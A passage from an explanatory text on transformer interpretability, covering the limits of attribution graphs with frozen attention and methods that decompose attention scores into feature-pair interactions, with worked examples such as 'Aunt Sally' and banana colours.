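Long paths are less reliable. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the substitute and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more with each further layer, especially in size. The researchers also often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, not just to zero, before the output changed noticeably. A graph may therefore show the right path but give a wrong estimate of how much of the behaviour depends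 on it.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention removes every path that works by changing where a head attends. In the IOI task, an attribution graph could show information about "Mary" passing through a name mover head to the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads made the name mover head attend to "Mary".

The attention head from the section on additivity shows how the three methods divide credit. Its weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while the value falls from 1 to 0, for a total change of 0.9. For the gradient method, we assume that both change at a constant rate.

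| Method | Route through the attention weight | Route through the value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating Path Effects | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Complete Path Contribution | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Linear attribution with frozen attention | no score | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Freezing attention gives the correct sum here by assigning the whole change to the value. If the value were 1 on both prompts, the head's output would still fall by 0.8, but the frozen calculation would not assign any of that change to a route.

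Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that freezing attention makes some graphs nearly useless. In one example, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which path patching can trace through an induction head's keys. The intervention checks also freeze attention, so they cannot reveal the omission.

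### Bringing attention back

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to explain attention. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the residual states at the query and key positions. If each state is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features,

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j\big),$$

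plus terms for biases and errors. Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices.

Scoring a path also requires knowing which heads carry each edge. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the residual stream with a new set of features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and its attention part is a simple sum over that layer's heads. However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt being studied.

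In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because of features that mark the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing these features from the keys of the selected heads made the model predict other typical aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

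In another case, the route matters as well as its endpoints. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features that determine the answer, but different heads carry the signal. One group of heads attends more strongly when the colour matches the fruit, and the other when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

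This extension still doesn't give each attention route an additive effect on the output. The feature pairs sum to the score before the softmax, but the softmax normalizes scores across positions. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and two feature pairs each add 1 to the first token's score while the second token's score is 0. The weight on the first token is 0.88 with both pairs, 0.73 with one and 0.50 with neither. Removing either pair alone lowers the weight by 0.15, but removing both lowers it by 0.38. Kamath and colleagues also have no automatic way to find features that matter because they draw attention away from competing positions.

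Later work tries to reduce the number of attention terms or make them easier to interpret. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, adds sparse attention units as nodes alongside the MLP features in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

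*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model to use sparser attention. In a task about opposites, the same five late-layer query-key pairs carried 80% of the attribution from features for "large" to the answer "small". The percentage uses absolute values, so it measures how concentrated the connections are, not how much patching them would weaken the answer.
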